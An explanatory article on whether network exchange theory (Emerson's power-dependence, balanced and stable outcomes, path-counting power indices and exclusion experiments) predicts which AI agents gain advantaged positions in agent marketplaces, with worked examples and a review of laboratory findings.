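# Does network exchange theory predict which AI agents gain privileged positions in agent marketplaces?

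## What is power-dependence, and what would it mean for an AI agent to be privileged?

Network exchange theory is a body of sociological work that explains bargaining results by the pattern of who can trade with whom. Its central claim is that this pattern is enough to make some traders strong and others weak, even when all of them are equally clever, rich and stubborn. The sociologist Richard Emerson laid its foundation in his article *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), and much of its evidence comes from laboratory experiments that he and Karen Cook began in the 1970s. Strictly, the name refers to a rival branch that David Willer and Barry Markovsky developed as a criticism of Emerson's approach, but writers also use it for the whole field.

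Sociologists developed the theory to explain people and organisations. AI agents, programs built on a language model that act for a user or firm, now also search, negotiate, buy, sell and hire. Whether the theory applies to them depends on its definition of power and on how closely their markets resemble the networks sociologists studied.

### Power as the other side's dependence

Emerson argued that power belongs to a relation between people, not to a person. Someone who dominates one neighbour may defer to another, so "X has power" is meaningless until we say over whom. He therefore criticised social scientists for identifying and ranking a town's powerful people, which treated power as a personal attribute. He deliberately left skills, traits and wealth out of the theory because an asset in one relation may be useless in the next.

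In place of traits he put dependence. Actor A's dependence on actor B rises with how much A wants the things B can help A get, and falls with how easily A can get them elsewhere. Alternatives have costs of their own, and these count too: a job offer that requires a long commute does less to free an employee from the present employer than one across the street. Emerson then defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance on B's part that A could overcome. The "could" matters. Power in this sense is a potential, and it may never show in anyone's behaviour, since A may never ask for anything that B minds giving. One equation joins the two definitions:

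P(ab) = D(ba)

A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, and B's power over A equals A's dependence on B. A's power advantage is its power over B minus B's power over A. When the two powers are equal, neither side dominates, but both may still have a great deal of power, as with two firms that cannot do without each other.

In a hypothetical marketplace, buyer agent A needs a data set worth $100 to its user, and supplier agent B can produce it for $20. At first, B is the only supplier and A is its only customer, so both gain from any price between $20 and $100. Then supplier C offers an equivalent data set for $70. A will now pay B at most $70, or $80 if checking C's data and opening an account there would cost another $10. A depends less on B because it can get the data elsewhere. A would also depend less on B if its user lost interest and the data became worth only $40, because A would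 then refuse to pay more than $40 whatever C charged.

Likewise, if B has time for only one job and another customer will pay $50 for it, B will refuse anything below $50. However well either agent argues, the buyer's dependence limits how high the price can go, which is the supplier's power, and the supplier's dependence limits how low it can go, which is the buyer's power.

Emerson noticed that his two variables resemble demand and supply, and one of his examples was a home builder who depends on a loan agent for capital. He did not say how the variables combine, which he considered a question for experiment, so the dollar limits above are only one way to fill in his definition. With C in the market and another customer waiting for B, the price can settle anywhere from $50 to $70 (or up to $80 if switching to C would cost A the extra $10), and the equation alone does not determine where.

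### From pairs to networks

Supplier C never deals with supplier B, and yet C's arrival changes what B can charge. Emerson made the same point with children. A and B are each other's only playmates and take turns deciding what to play. Then C moves into the neighbourhood and makes friends with A but not with B. Emerson predicted that A would slowly come to dominate B, without any of the three necessarily understanding why. He called two or more connected relations a "power network" and argued that what happens inside one relation depends on the whole of it. (He also described four "balancing operations", among them finding new partners and forming coalitions, that can shrink such an imbalance.)

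In 1972 Emerson extended the theory to larger networks, and he and Cook then tested it in the laboratory, according to *Social Exchange Networks*, a review of the experiments by Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel. An exchange network in this theory has at least three actors, each linked to at least one other. *A Natural Dynamics for Bargaining on Exchange Networks* (2009) models the network as a graph in which each node is an actor and each link between two actors i and j has a value w(ij), the sum of money they can share if they agree to trade. An actor's position is its place in this graph, which depends only on the links and not on the actor's abilities.

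What a position is worth depends on how the links affect one another. Links are negatively connected when a deal on one prevents a deal on another. A person selling a single snowboard has negatively connected links to everyone who wants it. Links are positively connected, in the sense that Neuhofer and colleagues use, when a deal on one does not prevent a deal on another. A firm selling copies of a data set is in that position, since the tenth sale takes nothing away from the first nine. (Some theorists keep "positive" for the narrower case where one deal makes another more likely.)

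Experimenters usually create negative connection with the one-exchange rule, which lets each actor complete only one deal per round. The completed deals then form a matching, a set of pairs in which nobody appears twice. In many networks, every matching leaves someone out. An actor whose possible partners have all traded with others ends the round without a deal, which is called exclusion. The risk of exclusion is the main way a network's shape leads to unequal bargains.

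Suppose buyer agent A sits between suppliers B and C, with 24 points to divide on each link and one deal per round for each agent. One supplier is then left out of every round. In *Exchange Networks*, a small computer simulation of such bargaining, Bonacich (2011) had actors offer more after a round in which they missed out and less after one in which they got a deal. If the increases and decreases were the same size, the two suppliers' offers would rise and fall without an overall increase, while A, which never misses out, would offer less and less. But people do not seem to react equally to the two outcomes. Thye, Lovaglia and Markovsky, in *Responses to Social Exchange and Social Exclusion in Networks*, found that the tendency to concede after an exclusion was significantly stronger than the tendency to demand more after a deal.

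Suppose both suppliers start by offering A 12 points, and that a supplier offers three points more after an exclusion and one point less after a deal. If A takes the better offer each time, which requires no skill, its first five deals bring it 12, 15, 14, 17 and 16 points, and by the twelfth round it gets all 24. The step sizes are invented, but A's share will drift upward as long as suppliers raise their offers more after an exclusion than they lower them after a deal. This example doesn't show whether AI agents react to exclusion as people do, and a program with no memory of the last round might not.

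Real markets often mix the two kinds of connection. A diner wants one dinner tonight, so the diner's links to restaurants are negatively connected, while a restaurant with empty tables can accept one diner without turning away another. This mix limits where the theory applies. Neuhofer and colleagues note that most of its models make predictions only for negatively connected networks, and that most of the experiments tested only those.

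### What an agent marketplace looks like

In an agent marketplace, AI agents on two or more sides find one another, agree on terms and transact. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated one built for research, in which assistant agents act for consumers and service agents act for businesses. For example, one consumer wants crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The assistant searches the platform's listings, writes to some of the restaurants it finds, receives proposals with items and prices, and pays for one. The platform handles registration, search, messages and payments. Assistants can search for restaurants, but restaurants have to wait for an assistant to write to them. The larger version of the simulation had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

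In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic gave 69 of its employees $100 each and had its language model, Claude, interview them about what they wanted to sell and buy. Agents built on Claude then bargained for them in a company messaging channel, with no human approving any deal. In the run whose deals were carried out, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and real goods such as a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls changed hands.

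Agents can also trade work, information and computing power. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) describes service markets where agents bid for tasks, buy data, pay to use tools and subcontract parts of a job. Some agents in these markets act as brokers or judge other agents' work. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) proposes a platform where an agent could borrow computing capacity against its future revenue. In June 2026, the cryptocurrency exchange OKX announced a marketplace where AI agents hire each other and settle the payments themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026).

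*The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) analysed 11.64 million payments made over 30 days on a single blockchain, Base, through x402, a protocol for payments between machines. Most were low-value, and there were many sellers relative to buyers. In Emerson's theory, this would make the sellers the weaker side only if they sell the same thing, because a seller whose service nobody else offers is hard to replace however many other sellers there are.

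### Three kinds of privilege

A privileged position is a lasting advantage, so one lucky bargain does not make one. The advantage can take three forms.

One measure of privilege is the share of the gain an agent keeps per deal. The gain is the difference between what the item is worth to the buyer and what it costs the seller, and the price determines how they split it. In the data example, the gain is $80, and at a price of $70 the supplier keeps $50 of it. Laboratory researchers can measure this share exactly because they set the sum to be divided, but an observer of a live marketplace usually sees only the price.

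An agent can also be privileged in the number of deals it completes. Under the one-exchange rule, nobody can complete more than one deal per round, so actors differ only in how often they are excluded. Where links are positively connected, this limit doesn't apply, and an agent can do very well just by completing many deals.

The last is control of access, the extent to which other agents can reach their partners only through this one. A broker that hands out subcontracts has it, and so does whoever runs the search. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* proposes a platform where a search returns agents ranked by how well they match the request and by reputation, price and availability. The operator of such a ranking can affect which agents get considered without bargaining with anyone.

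An agent can have one of these advantages without the other. Suppose every deal creates a gain of $10. A supplier that keeps 80 percent of the gain on five deals earns $40, and a supplier that keeps 20 percent on forty deals earns $80. The first has the better position by share of each deal, and the second by total earnings. Some network exchange theorists expect this trade-off. Neuhofer and colleagues describe a model in which an actor with many links gains more from each deal but may trade less often, because others expect such an actor to bargain hard and go elsewhere.

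AI agents can produce the opposite case. Bansal and colleagues found that the models they tested in 2025 had a severe bias towards the first proposal they received, which made speed 10 to 30 times as advantageous as quality. A supplier whose only strength is speed could therefore make the most deals without keeping an unusually large share of the value of any of them.

### Two assumptions and a rival explanation

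The theory needs fixed exchange rules to predict outcomes from a network. In the standard experiment, as Neuhofer and colleagues describe it, researchers randomly assign each participant a position for the whole experiment. Pairs trade offers on how to divide a fixed sum, and they get nothing if they don't agree before time runs out. In an agent marketplace, somebody can change the rules while trade goes on. Bansal and colleagues designed their platform so that an operator can add an action, such as a refund or a review, and agents can discover it by querying the platform for the actions currently available. An agent that had capacity for only one job may also take on a second by borrowing or subcontracting, and then links that were negatively connected no longer are.

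The theory also requires the researcher to know every link in the network, because its predictions are calculated from those links. Participants do not need this knowledge. Cook and Emerson's group deliberately restricted what it told participants, while many later experimenters showed them the whole network. In a marketplace, perhaps nobody knows every link. The assistants in *Magentic Marketplace* do not initially know which businesses can fill an order or at what price, and the businesses do not know the customers' budgets. A supplier that no search ever returns is effectively not an alternative, even if it would have made the best offer.

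Even where both assumptions hold, the agent that gains may simply be the more capable one, whatever its position in the network. Emerson set this explanation aside at the start, but Anthropic has direct evidence that capability matters. Alongside the run that decided the real trades, the company ran parallel versions of its marketplace. In two of them, it randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.5, then its frontier model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with the stronger model completed about two more deals on average. Across all the runs, the stronger model got $2.68 more for the same item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, the same seller sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer for $38 through the weaker model and $65 through the stronger one.

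That effect is real, and Emerson's equation has no term for it. But it does not show that position is unimportant, because Anthropic did not set out to give some agents better alternatives than others. To compare the two explanations, an experimenter has to both move the same model between strong and weak positions and put different models in the same position, but *Project Deal* only swapped the models.

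## How does the theory turn a network into a prediction of who gains?

Under Emerson's equation, the price in the data-set example could be anywhere from $50 to $70. To predict a number from a network, theorists had to add a rule for dividing the gains that the two sides' alternatives don't settle. They also had to value alternatives that depend on bargains elsewhere in the network.

### The outside option plus half the surplus

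The rule for dividing a deal's value comes from John Nash's theory of two-person bargaining. *Convergence of Local Dynamics to Balanced Outcomes in Exchange Networks* (Azar, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2009) explains that each player first gets the value of its outside option, the best result it could get by leaving the negotiation. The two players then split the remaining surplus equally. If their combined outside options are worth more than the deal, they don't trade.

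The gain from trade in the data-set example is $80. The buyer could get $30 by going to supplier C, who charges $70, and the supplier could get $30 by serving the other customer, who pays $50. They split the remaining $20 equally, so each ends up with $40 and the price is $60. If switching to C would cost the buyer $10, its outside option falls to $20 and the price rises to $65, even though the buyer never switches.

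In general, if actors i and j share a link worth w(ij) and have outside options o(i) and o(j), the surplus s and the shares x(i) and x(j) are:

s = w(ij) − o(i) − o(j)

x(i) = o(i) + s/2

x(j) = o(j) + s/2

The outside options in this example were fixed prices, but in a network they change with the other bargains. What C will accept depends on what C could get from its other partners, so a theorist has to work out all the bargains together.

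### Stable and balanced outcomes

From here on, every link is worth 1 unless stated otherwise, and each actor can complete one deal per round. An outcome specifies which pairs trade and what share each actor gets. Trading partners' shares add up to 1, and an actor without a deal gets 0.

Many outcomes would fall apart at once. Suppose two actors share a link but trade with other partners, and one of them gets 0.5 and the other 0.3. A deal between them would create 1, so both could do better by dropping their present partners. An outcome is stable if no unused link offers such an opportunity, which means that for every pair who could trade but don't:

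x(i) + x(j) ≥ 1

Economists call the set of stable outcomes the core.

Stability often allows many outcomes, and balance selects among them. An actor's outside option is the most it could get by luring away one of its other possible partners. To lure k, who already gets x(k), the actor must offer at least x(k), so it can keep at most 1 − x(k). An actor with nobody else to approach has an outside option of 0. An outcome is balanced if it is stable and every trading pair splits its 1 unit according to Nash's rule, given these outside options.

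The same condition has a second form:

x(i) − o(i) = x(j) − o(j)

Each side of this equation is the amount one partner would lose if the deal fell through. Cook and Toshio Yamagishi developed the condition from Emerson's theory in 1992. They called such a relation equi-dependent, as Neuhofer and colleagues explain, because the partners depend on each other equally at that split. Azar and colleagues also credit Rochford, an economist who introduced the idea independently. The shares can be far from equal, because an actor with good alternatives can demand more, and its share grows until it would lose as much from a breakdown as its partner would.

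### Three, four and five actors in a line

In the three-actor line A–B–C, B can trade with either neighbour, and the three shares are a, b and c. If B trades with A, C gets nothing, so c = 0. Stability on the unused link between B and C requires b + c ≥ 1, so B must get everything and A gets nothing. The same reasoning applies if B trades with C. Whatever one end actor offers B, the other would rather offer slightly more than get nothing. In an experiment where 24 points per link are split in whole numbers, even one point is better than nothing, so the practical prediction is that B takes nearly all of them.

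This result depends on C being as good a partner as A. Bayati, Borgs and colleagues (2010), in *Bargaining dynamics in exchange networks*, work through a line in which one of the middle actor's links is worth 2 and the other is worth 1. The middle actor trades on the better link, and the other link gives it an outside option of 1. The two partners split the remaining 1 equally, so the middle actor gets 1.5 and its partner gets 0.5. The weaker link therefore raises the middle actor's share above the 1 it would get from an equal split, but doesn't give it the full 2.

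With a fourth actor, the line becomes A–B–C–D. B and C can't trade with each other in a stable outcome, because A and D would then have nothing, so stability would require B and C to get at least 1 each, and they have only 1 to share. So A trades with B, and C with D. Stability then requires only that b + c ≥ 1, where b and c are the shares B and C receive. Many splits meet this condition, including one where B gets nothing and C gets everything in its trade with D.

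Balance narrows the range to a single point. A has nobody else to approach, so its outside option is 0. B could turn to C and keep 1 − c. The surplus between A and B is therefore 1 − (1 − c), or c, and B gets its outside option plus half of that:

b = (1 − c) + c/2 = 1 − c/2

The same reasoning for C gives c = 1 − b/2. Substituting one equation into the other gives b = 1/2 + b/4, so b = 2/3. Each middle actor gets 2/3 and each end actor gets 1/3. With 24 points on each link, each middle actor gets 16 and each end actor gets 8, and *The Power-Dependence Solution to Five Exchange Networks* (Bonacich, 2011) gives the same figures for this line.

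Lecture slides from the University of Toronto compare this outcome with two others that are stable but not balanced. If everyone gets 1/2, B could get 1/2 from C while A has no other partner, so Nash's rule would raise B's share to 3/4. If both middle actors get 3/4, B would have to offer C 3/4 to lure it away, which leaves B an outside option of only 1/4, and the rule would lower B's share to 5/8. The rule leaves B's share unchanged only at 2/3. Actors don't have to solve the equations to get there, because several simple bargaining procedures approach the balanced outcome using only local information.

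B does worse in the four-actor line than in the three-actor line, although it has the same number of partners in both. In the three-actor line, B's alternative partner would otherwise get nothing, so it would accept almost any offer. In the four-actor line, that partner is C, who does as well as B.

In the five-actor line A–B–C–D–E, at most two deals are possible, so someone has to miss out. E misses out if the deals are A–B and C–D, C if they are A–B and D–E, and A if they are B–C and D–E. Wolitzky (2022) proves in *Bargaining and Intermediation in Networks* that an actor gets 0 in a stable outcome if the others could create just as much value without it. The others must already be getting all of that value, because otherwise they could do better on their own. This applies to A, C and E, so B and D get everything.

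C is the most central actor in this network, with as many partners as B and D and a shorter average distance to everyone else. Yet the theory ranks it level with the two ends, because B and D are each also linked to an actor with no other partner. C can't refuse a poor offer from B, since B will trade with A instead. Dronen and Lv (2011), in *Return probability and k-step measures*, report that the usual centrality measures failed to predict the results of an early experiment by Cook and colleagues. Those measures are based on an actor's number of links, its closeness to others, or how often it lies on the shortest route between them.

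### The stem and the triangle

The four-actor stem is a triangle with a tail. B, C and D are all linked to one another, and A is linked only to B. Everyone can trade if A pairs with B and C pairs with D. C and D have the same outside option, which is to lure B, so each gets 1/2 of their deal. B's outside option is to lure C or D, which is worth 1/2, and A has no outside option. That leaves a surplus of 1/2 for A and B to split equally, so B gets 3/4 and A gets 1/4.

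B has a better position than in the four-actor line, where it got 2/3, because it can now lure C with a smaller share. In the line, C could get 2/3 because its partner had no one else to trade with. In the stem, D can trade with B as easily as C can, so C gets only 1/2. B never trades with C or D in the balanced outcome, but its links to them improve its terms with A.

Removing A leaves the triangle, for which the calculation has no stable solution. Suppose B and C trade and D gets nothing. D would then accept any share from either of them, so a stable deal would have to give B and C at least 1 each, but they have only 1 to divide. Whichever two actors trade, the third can break up their deal by offering one of them more, and the new deal is just as vulnerable. The University of Toronto slides suggest that the winners would be whichever two settle just before the deadline. All three positions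 are the same, so none gives an advantage, though speed and timing could.

### Counting paths

Willer and Markovsky's branch of the field used a different calculation that requires no assumption about how bargainers split a surplus. In 1988 Markovsky, Willer and Patton proposed the graph-theoretic power index, which counts the paths leading out from an actor. According to Centrality Zoo's *graph theoretic power index gpi*, paths with an odd number of links are an advantage and those with an even number are a disadvantage.

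The reason is easiest to see in a line. One link away is a possible partner. Two links away is somebody else who could trade with that partner, and so a rival. Three links away is an actor who might trade with the rival and take it out of the competition. The index adds the odd paths and subtracts the even ones:

index(i) = m(i1) − m(i2) + m(i3) − m(i4) + …

Here m(ik) is the number of non-intersecting paths of length k that start at actor i, meaning paths that share only i. Dronen and Lv stop the sum at the network's diameter, the distance between the two actors furthest apart.

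| Position | Length 1 | Length 2 | Length 3 | Length 4 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-actor line, A or D | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 1 |
| Four-actor line, B or C | 2 | 1 | 0 | – | 1 |
| Five-actor line, A or E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Five-actor line, B or D | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Five-actor line, C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The index agrees with the balanced outcome for the five-actor line. B and D score 2, and the ends score 0. C also scores 0, because its two rivals subtract as much as its two partners add. But in the four-actor line every position scores 1, although the balanced outcome gives the middle actors twice as much as the ends.

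The tie arises because the index gives a distant helper the same weight as a direct partner. A has one partner, B, and one rival for B, which is C. It also has a helper, D, who might trade with C and so offsets the rival. B has two partners, A and C, and one rival, D, who also wants to trade with C. But B is certain of a deal because A can trade with nobody else, while A may be left out if C chooses B over D.

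### How exclusion separates strong from weak power

According to Dronen and Lv, later versions of the index replaced path counts with an actor's probability of being without a deal. Neuhofer and colleagues credit Markovsky, Skvoretz, Willer and Lovaglia (1993) with adding exclusion to the theory and, with it, the distinction between strong-power and weak-power networks.

*Improving the Precision and Parsimony of Network Exchange Theory* (Emanuelson, 2005) defines three types of network solely by exclusion, meaning failure to get a deal. In a strong-power network, every position is either high-power or low-power. Actors in high-power positions always get a deal. The low-power positions, of which there are at least two, link only to high-power ones, and at least one of their occupants must miss out. The three-actor and five-actor lines are examples. In an equal-power network, such as the triangle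 or an isolated pair, every position has the same chance of a deal. All other networks, including the four-actor line and the stem, are weak-power.

The difference depends on whether someone must be left out. In the three-actor line, someone is left out of every round whatever anyone offers, so the pressure to concede continues. In the four-actor line, everyone can trade. Once A–B and C–D deals are in place, an end actor has not recently been excluded, so the pressure on it eases before it has conceded everything.

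If each actor in the four-actor line picks a partner at random, the ends can still be excluded. A can only pick B, and D can only pick C. B picks A half the time and C half the time, and C picks B half the time and D half the time. In one case out of four, B and C pick each other, so A and D cannot trade. In the other three cases, everyone eventually trades. The chance of a deal is therefore 0.75 for the ends and 1 for the middle actors, as Emanuelson reports.

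Network exchange theorists used these chances to predict outcomes in weak-power networks. In the simplest version, called GPI-R, an actor's fallback is half the value of the link multiplied by the actor's chance of a deal. For a link worth 24 points, the fallback is 9 for an end actor and 12 for a middle one. An actor's best hope is its fallback plus 12. The model predicts the split at which both partners have equal "resistance", which compares how far an offer falls short of an actor's best hope with how far it exceeds the fallback. Since the distance between fallback and best hope is 12 for both, the partners equally divide the 3 points left after both fallbacks. The end actor gets 10.5 and the middle actor gets 13.5.

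So in this model too, each actor gets its fallback plus half the surplus, but the fallback is calculated differently. Cook and Yamagishi derived it from the deals that an actor's other partners have made, while the GPI-R model bases it on the chance of getting any deal at all. Emanuelson also describes two variants, one that takes account of the number of links and one that squares the chances. They give the middle actor 14.5 and about 14.6 points, and balance gives it 16. All four calculations favour the middle over the ends, but its advantage over an equal split of 12 ranges from 1.5 points to 4.

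### When a balanced outcome exists

The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Éva Tardos found a way to tell whether a network is more like the stem or more like the triangle without first calculating its outcome. It works for networks of any shape, with any values on the links. According to *A Natural Dynamics for Bargaining on Exchange Networks*, they proved that a network has a balanced outcome if and only if it has a stable one, and that it has a stable one if and only if a certain linear program, a relaxed version of the maximum-weight matching problem, has a solution in whole numbers.

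A maximum-weight matching is the set of deals that creates the most total value when each actor can make at most one deal. The relaxed version lets actors split their one deal between partners, such as half with one and half with another. A stable outcome exists if and only if split deals can't create more total value than whole deals. Whenever stable outcomes exist, at least one of them is also balanced.

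In the triangle, each actor can make half a deal with each of the others. This uses everyone's full allowance and creates 1.5 in total, while whole deals create only 1. For an outcome to be stable, the shares of every pair must add up to at least 1. Adding these three conditions counts each share twice, so the three shares must total at least 1.5. No division of a single deal worth 1 can meet that requirement.

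The same argument works in general. By the duality theorem of linear programming, the smallest total that satisfies every stability condition equals the largest total that fractional deals can create. Whole deals can cover that total only if they create as much as fractional deals can. The stem contains a triangle but still has a stable outcome, because two whole deals create 2 and its four actors can't create more than that even with fractional deals.

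Bayati and colleagues attribute the link between stability and whole-number solutions to earlier work by Sotomayor. They add that every stable outcome uses a maximum-weight matching. The theory therefore predicts which deals take place and how the partners divide the gains. It also predicts that no other set of deals would have created more total value, however unequal the shares.

Markets with separate buyers and sellers always pass the test. Wolitzky's lectures show that such a market has prices at which supply equals demand, and the resulting payoffs are stable. A triangle can't form when every link joins a buyer to a seller, but it could form among three agents that subcontract work to one another, because each might hire either of the other two.

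### Two sellers and three buyers

Consider an agent marketplace with two sellers and three buyers. Every buyer can trade with every seller, every deal creates a gain of 1, and each agent has time for one deal. Only two deals are possible, so one buyer is left out. That buyer would accept any price from either seller that left it slightly better off, so the outcome is stable only if each seller gets the full gain of 1. The two buyers that trade therefore gain nothing.

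With a third seller, everyone can trade. If one seller were getting more than another, the buyer paying the higher price could trade with the cheaper seller instead, and both could gain. So in a stable outcome, all three sellers must get the same share p, and all three buyers must get 1 − p. Stability doesn't determine p, which can be anything from 0 to 1.

Balance doesn't determine the price either, even though it picks an equal split for a single buyer and seller. A lone pair have no alternatives, so the whole gain is surplus and they halve it. With three pairs, a seller can replace its buyer on the same terms, so every seller's outside option is p and every buyer's is 1 − p. These add up to 1, which leaves no surplus to halve, so any common price satisfies balance. *A Natural Dynamics for Bargaining on Exchange Networks* describes the general form of this problem as an alternating cycle,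 a ring in which every second link carries a deal. The network doesn't determine any actor's share in such a ring, though fixing one share would determine all the others.

The price is still undetermined with 300 sellers and 300 buyers, because the same argument applies as with three of each. Adding a fourth seller to the three sellers and three buyers does determine the price, because one seller must then miss out, and the buyers take everything.

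| Sellers | Buyers | Deals | Each seller gets | Each buyer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | p, anywhere from 0 to 1 | 1 − p |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Two newcomers have moved the original sellers from one extreme to the other, though the original sellers' own abilities haven't changed. The result would be less extreme if the buyers differed. Suppose there are two sellers again, but a deal with the third buyer creates a gain of only 0.5. That buyer can't offer a seller more than 0.5, so each seller's share can settle anywhere from 0.5 to 1.

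The headcount determines who gains only because every buyer can reach every seller. If there are still two sellers and three buyers, but one seller is linked to all three buyers and the other to just one, then two buyers can reach only the well-connected seller. One of them has to miss out, so that seller gets 1 and both of these buyers get 0. The other seller trades with its only buyer. The seller has no alternative, and the buyer's alternative is worthless because the well-connected seller already gets 1. They split the gain equally, so this seller doesn't benefit from the shortage of sellers.

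Wolitzky uses a theorem from graph theory, the Dulmage–Mendelsohn decomposition, to sort the agents in any buyer–seller network where every link is worth 1 into three groups. An agent is under-demanded and gets 0 if at least one largest possible set of deals leaves it out. Its possible partners are over-demanded and get 1. The remaining agents are perfectly matched, which means that they always trade, and always with one another. Stability determines the exact shares of the first two groups, but it does not determine the price at which perfectly matched agents trade.

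To fill that gap, Wolitzky has to specify how the agents bargain. In a model where the two sides take turns making offers, there is an equilibrium in which perfectly matched agents get 1/(1 + δ) if their side makes the first offer and δ/(1 + δ) if it doesn't. Here δ is how much an agent values a deal in the next period relative to the same deal now. If δ is 0.9, the shares are about 0.53 and 0.47. The split is close to equal because the sides take turns and are equally patient, not because of the network.

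### How much each prediction assumes

The extreme predictions, for the three-actor line, the five-actor line and the market with two sellers, follow from stability alone, and the outcome will be stable if actors notice a better deal and take it. The predictions of 2/3 in the four-actor line and 3/4 in the stem also assume that bargainers divide the surplus equally. Two AI agents built on different models might not divide it that way, and a middle actor in the four-actor line could then get more or less than 2/3 without any change in the network.

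Even the extreme predictions treat each round separately, but most experiments run for many rounds. Whitmeyer (1997), in *Applying General Equilibrium Analysis & Game Theory to Exchange Networks*, argues that repetition gives weak actors a way to avoid the extreme outcome. In the three-actor line, A and C could sit out alternate rounds. B would then have only one partner each time, as in an isolated pair, and any split would be possible. With 24 points to divide in each round, B could average anywhere from 0 to 24, and A and C could each average up to 12. Whitmeyer considers it rational for them to abstain, because if both take part, the one excluded too often will start to make concessions and undermine the other.

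The arrangement is hard to keep. If A demands 20 of the 24 points in its round, B and C would both gain from a deal at 12 each, and only C's expectation of future rounds holds it back. Whitmeyer rules out a lasting pact between two trading partners because exchange networks usually can't enforce one, and an agreement to abstain has the same weakness. Still, the argument shows that one actor takes everything only if the weak actors compete in every round. In the four-actor line, nobody has to miss a deal, so Whitmeyer sees no reason for anyone to sit out, and repetition doesn't change the set of stable outcomes.

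These calculations barely address another kind of privilege, the number of deals an agent makes. In the market with two sellers, the theory predicts a share of 0 for every buyer and gives no reason to expect one buyer to trade more often than another. If the same buyer agent failed to get a deal round after round, the cause would have to be something other than its network position, such as slow replies or a low search ranking.

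## How well did the theory predict human bargaining?

In laboratory experiments, people in positions that count as strong under the theory earned more than people in weak ones, but usually by less than the balanced outcome predicts. Researchers have mostly agreed about who gains but have argued for decades about how much.

### Power from the value of links

One of the earliest experiments, reported in Cook and Emerson's *Power, Equity and Commitment in Exchange Networks* (1978), varied how much the links were worth. According to Neuhofer and colleagues, everyone had the same number of possible partners. In the balanced network, all links were equally valuable. In the unbalanced one, a deal with the central actor was worth more than a deal between two of the others.

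An example with invented numbers shows why this should matter. Suppose four actors, A, B, C and D, can all trade with one another, and each can make one deal per round. If every link is worth 24 points, the only stable outcome gives everyone 12. Now suppose A's links stay at 24 and the links among B, C and D fall to 8. The most valuable set of deals pairs A with one of the others, say B, and leaves C and D to share 8, so one of those two gets 4 or less. A must then get at least 20, because otherwise A and that actor would both gain by trading with each other. B must get at least 4 for the same reason. These minimums add up to 24, so A gets exactly 20 and B gets 4.

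Nobody is excluded from a deal in this example, and A has no more partners than anyone else. A is strong because B's other deals are worth so little, which is Emerson's idea of dependence.

The results matched the prediction. The difference between the central actor's earnings and everyone else's became very small in the balanced network but persisted in the unbalanced one. Cook and Emerson found that people in the strong position used their power even though they did not know their position or how much power it gave them, so they were not simply demanding more because an experimenter had told them they were powerful. In *Structural Power and Emotional Processes in Negotiation*, Lawler and Yoon (1995) also concluded from later experiments that the effect does not depend on awareness.

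Cook and Emerson also found that commitment and a concern for equity limited the use of power. Commitment means trading repeatedly with the same partner although others are available. An alternative improves an actor's terms only if the actor might take it. If B expects A to come back whatever C offers, C's offers don't help A get better terms from B.

In *Commitment in exchange relations*, Lawler and Yoon argue that repeated agreements create mild good feelings, which can keep two partners together even when someone else offers as much or more. They predicted that this would happen most between partners who have equal power and depend heavily on each other, and tested the theory in three laboratory experiments. When power was unequal, women formed stronger commitments than men did, so the same network could produce different bargains depending on who was in it.

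### Why the most central person did not win

Cook and Emerson published a second experiment in 1983 with Mary Gillmore and Yamagishi, and its design became the standard for later work. The researchers restricted what the five participants knew. Neuhofer and colleagues explain that this was meant to limit the effect of equity concerns on the bargains.

Cook and colleagues tested power-dependence theory against centrality, which gives different predictions about who is powerful in networks such as the five-actor line. The results favoured power-dependence theory. However, only the five-person network was tested with people, and larger networks were simulated by computer. A simulation shows what would happen if actors followed the programmed rules, so only the five-person sessions are evidence about human bargaining.

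Bonacich's *Power and Centrality* accepts that centrality does not produce power in exchange networks and proposes a more general measure that can cover both these networks and those where centrality does produce power. An actor's score is the sum of 1 + β·c(j) over its partners j, where c(j) is partner j's own score. If β is positive, well-connected partners raise an actor's score, as they would for someone collecting information. If β is negative, they lower it, because a partner with many other options is hard to bargain with.

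| Position in the five-actor line | Score if β = 0.5 | Score if β = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ends (A and E) | 8 | 0 |
| Next to the ends (B and D) | 14 | 2 |
| Middle (C) | 16 | 0 |

The middle actor ranks first when β is positive but ties with the end actors when β is negative. In the negative case, only B and D have any power, as the stable outcome predicts. The two columns use the same links and differ only in the sign of β, which depends on whether one deal rules out another.

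### The contest between formulas

Markovsky, Willer and Patton's 1988 index only ranked positions, so it did not predict the size of a split. Later theories predicted how many points each actor would get, and researchers began to test them against one another.

In *Exclusion and Power*, Skvoretz and Willer (1993) compared four theories, including Cook and Yamagishi's equi-dependence model, and found that their own new theory, based on resistance, fitted best. Two years later, Lovaglia, Skvoretz, Willer and Markovsky tested the same theories along with some new models and found GPI-RD, the version of GPI-R that also counts each actor's links, the most accurate. Willer and Emanuelson compared ten theories in 2008, and Neuhofer and colleagues report that the simpler GPI-R came first and equi-dependence ninth.

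In all three comparisons, the theory that performed best was one that at least one of the researchers had helped to develop. This is a reason to treat the results with caution, but not to dismiss them. Peter Burke, a sociologist with a rival theory, also found in 1997 that GPI-R was more accurate than GPI-RD, with an average error of 1.6 points compared with 2.1.

Researchers also disagreed about what counted as a good fit. Kazuo Yamaguchi proposed a theory in 1996 and reported that it did at least as well as two leading competitors. Markovsky, Willer and two colleagues replied in *Power in Exchange Networks* (1997) that Yamaguchi had chosen some of the model's parameter values arbitrarily and that, with corrected values, the model fitted none of the available data. A formula with an adjustable parameter can match known results, so a better test is whether it predicts the results for a network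 that nobody has tested yet.

Emanuelson (2005) came closer to such a test by adding five networks that earlier comparisons had not used. Undergraduates in separate rooms bargained by computer over 24 points per link. They could see the whole network and everyone's payoffs, and were paid according to the points they earned. Each person took a turn in every position, usually for four rounds, and Emanuelson discarded the first round.

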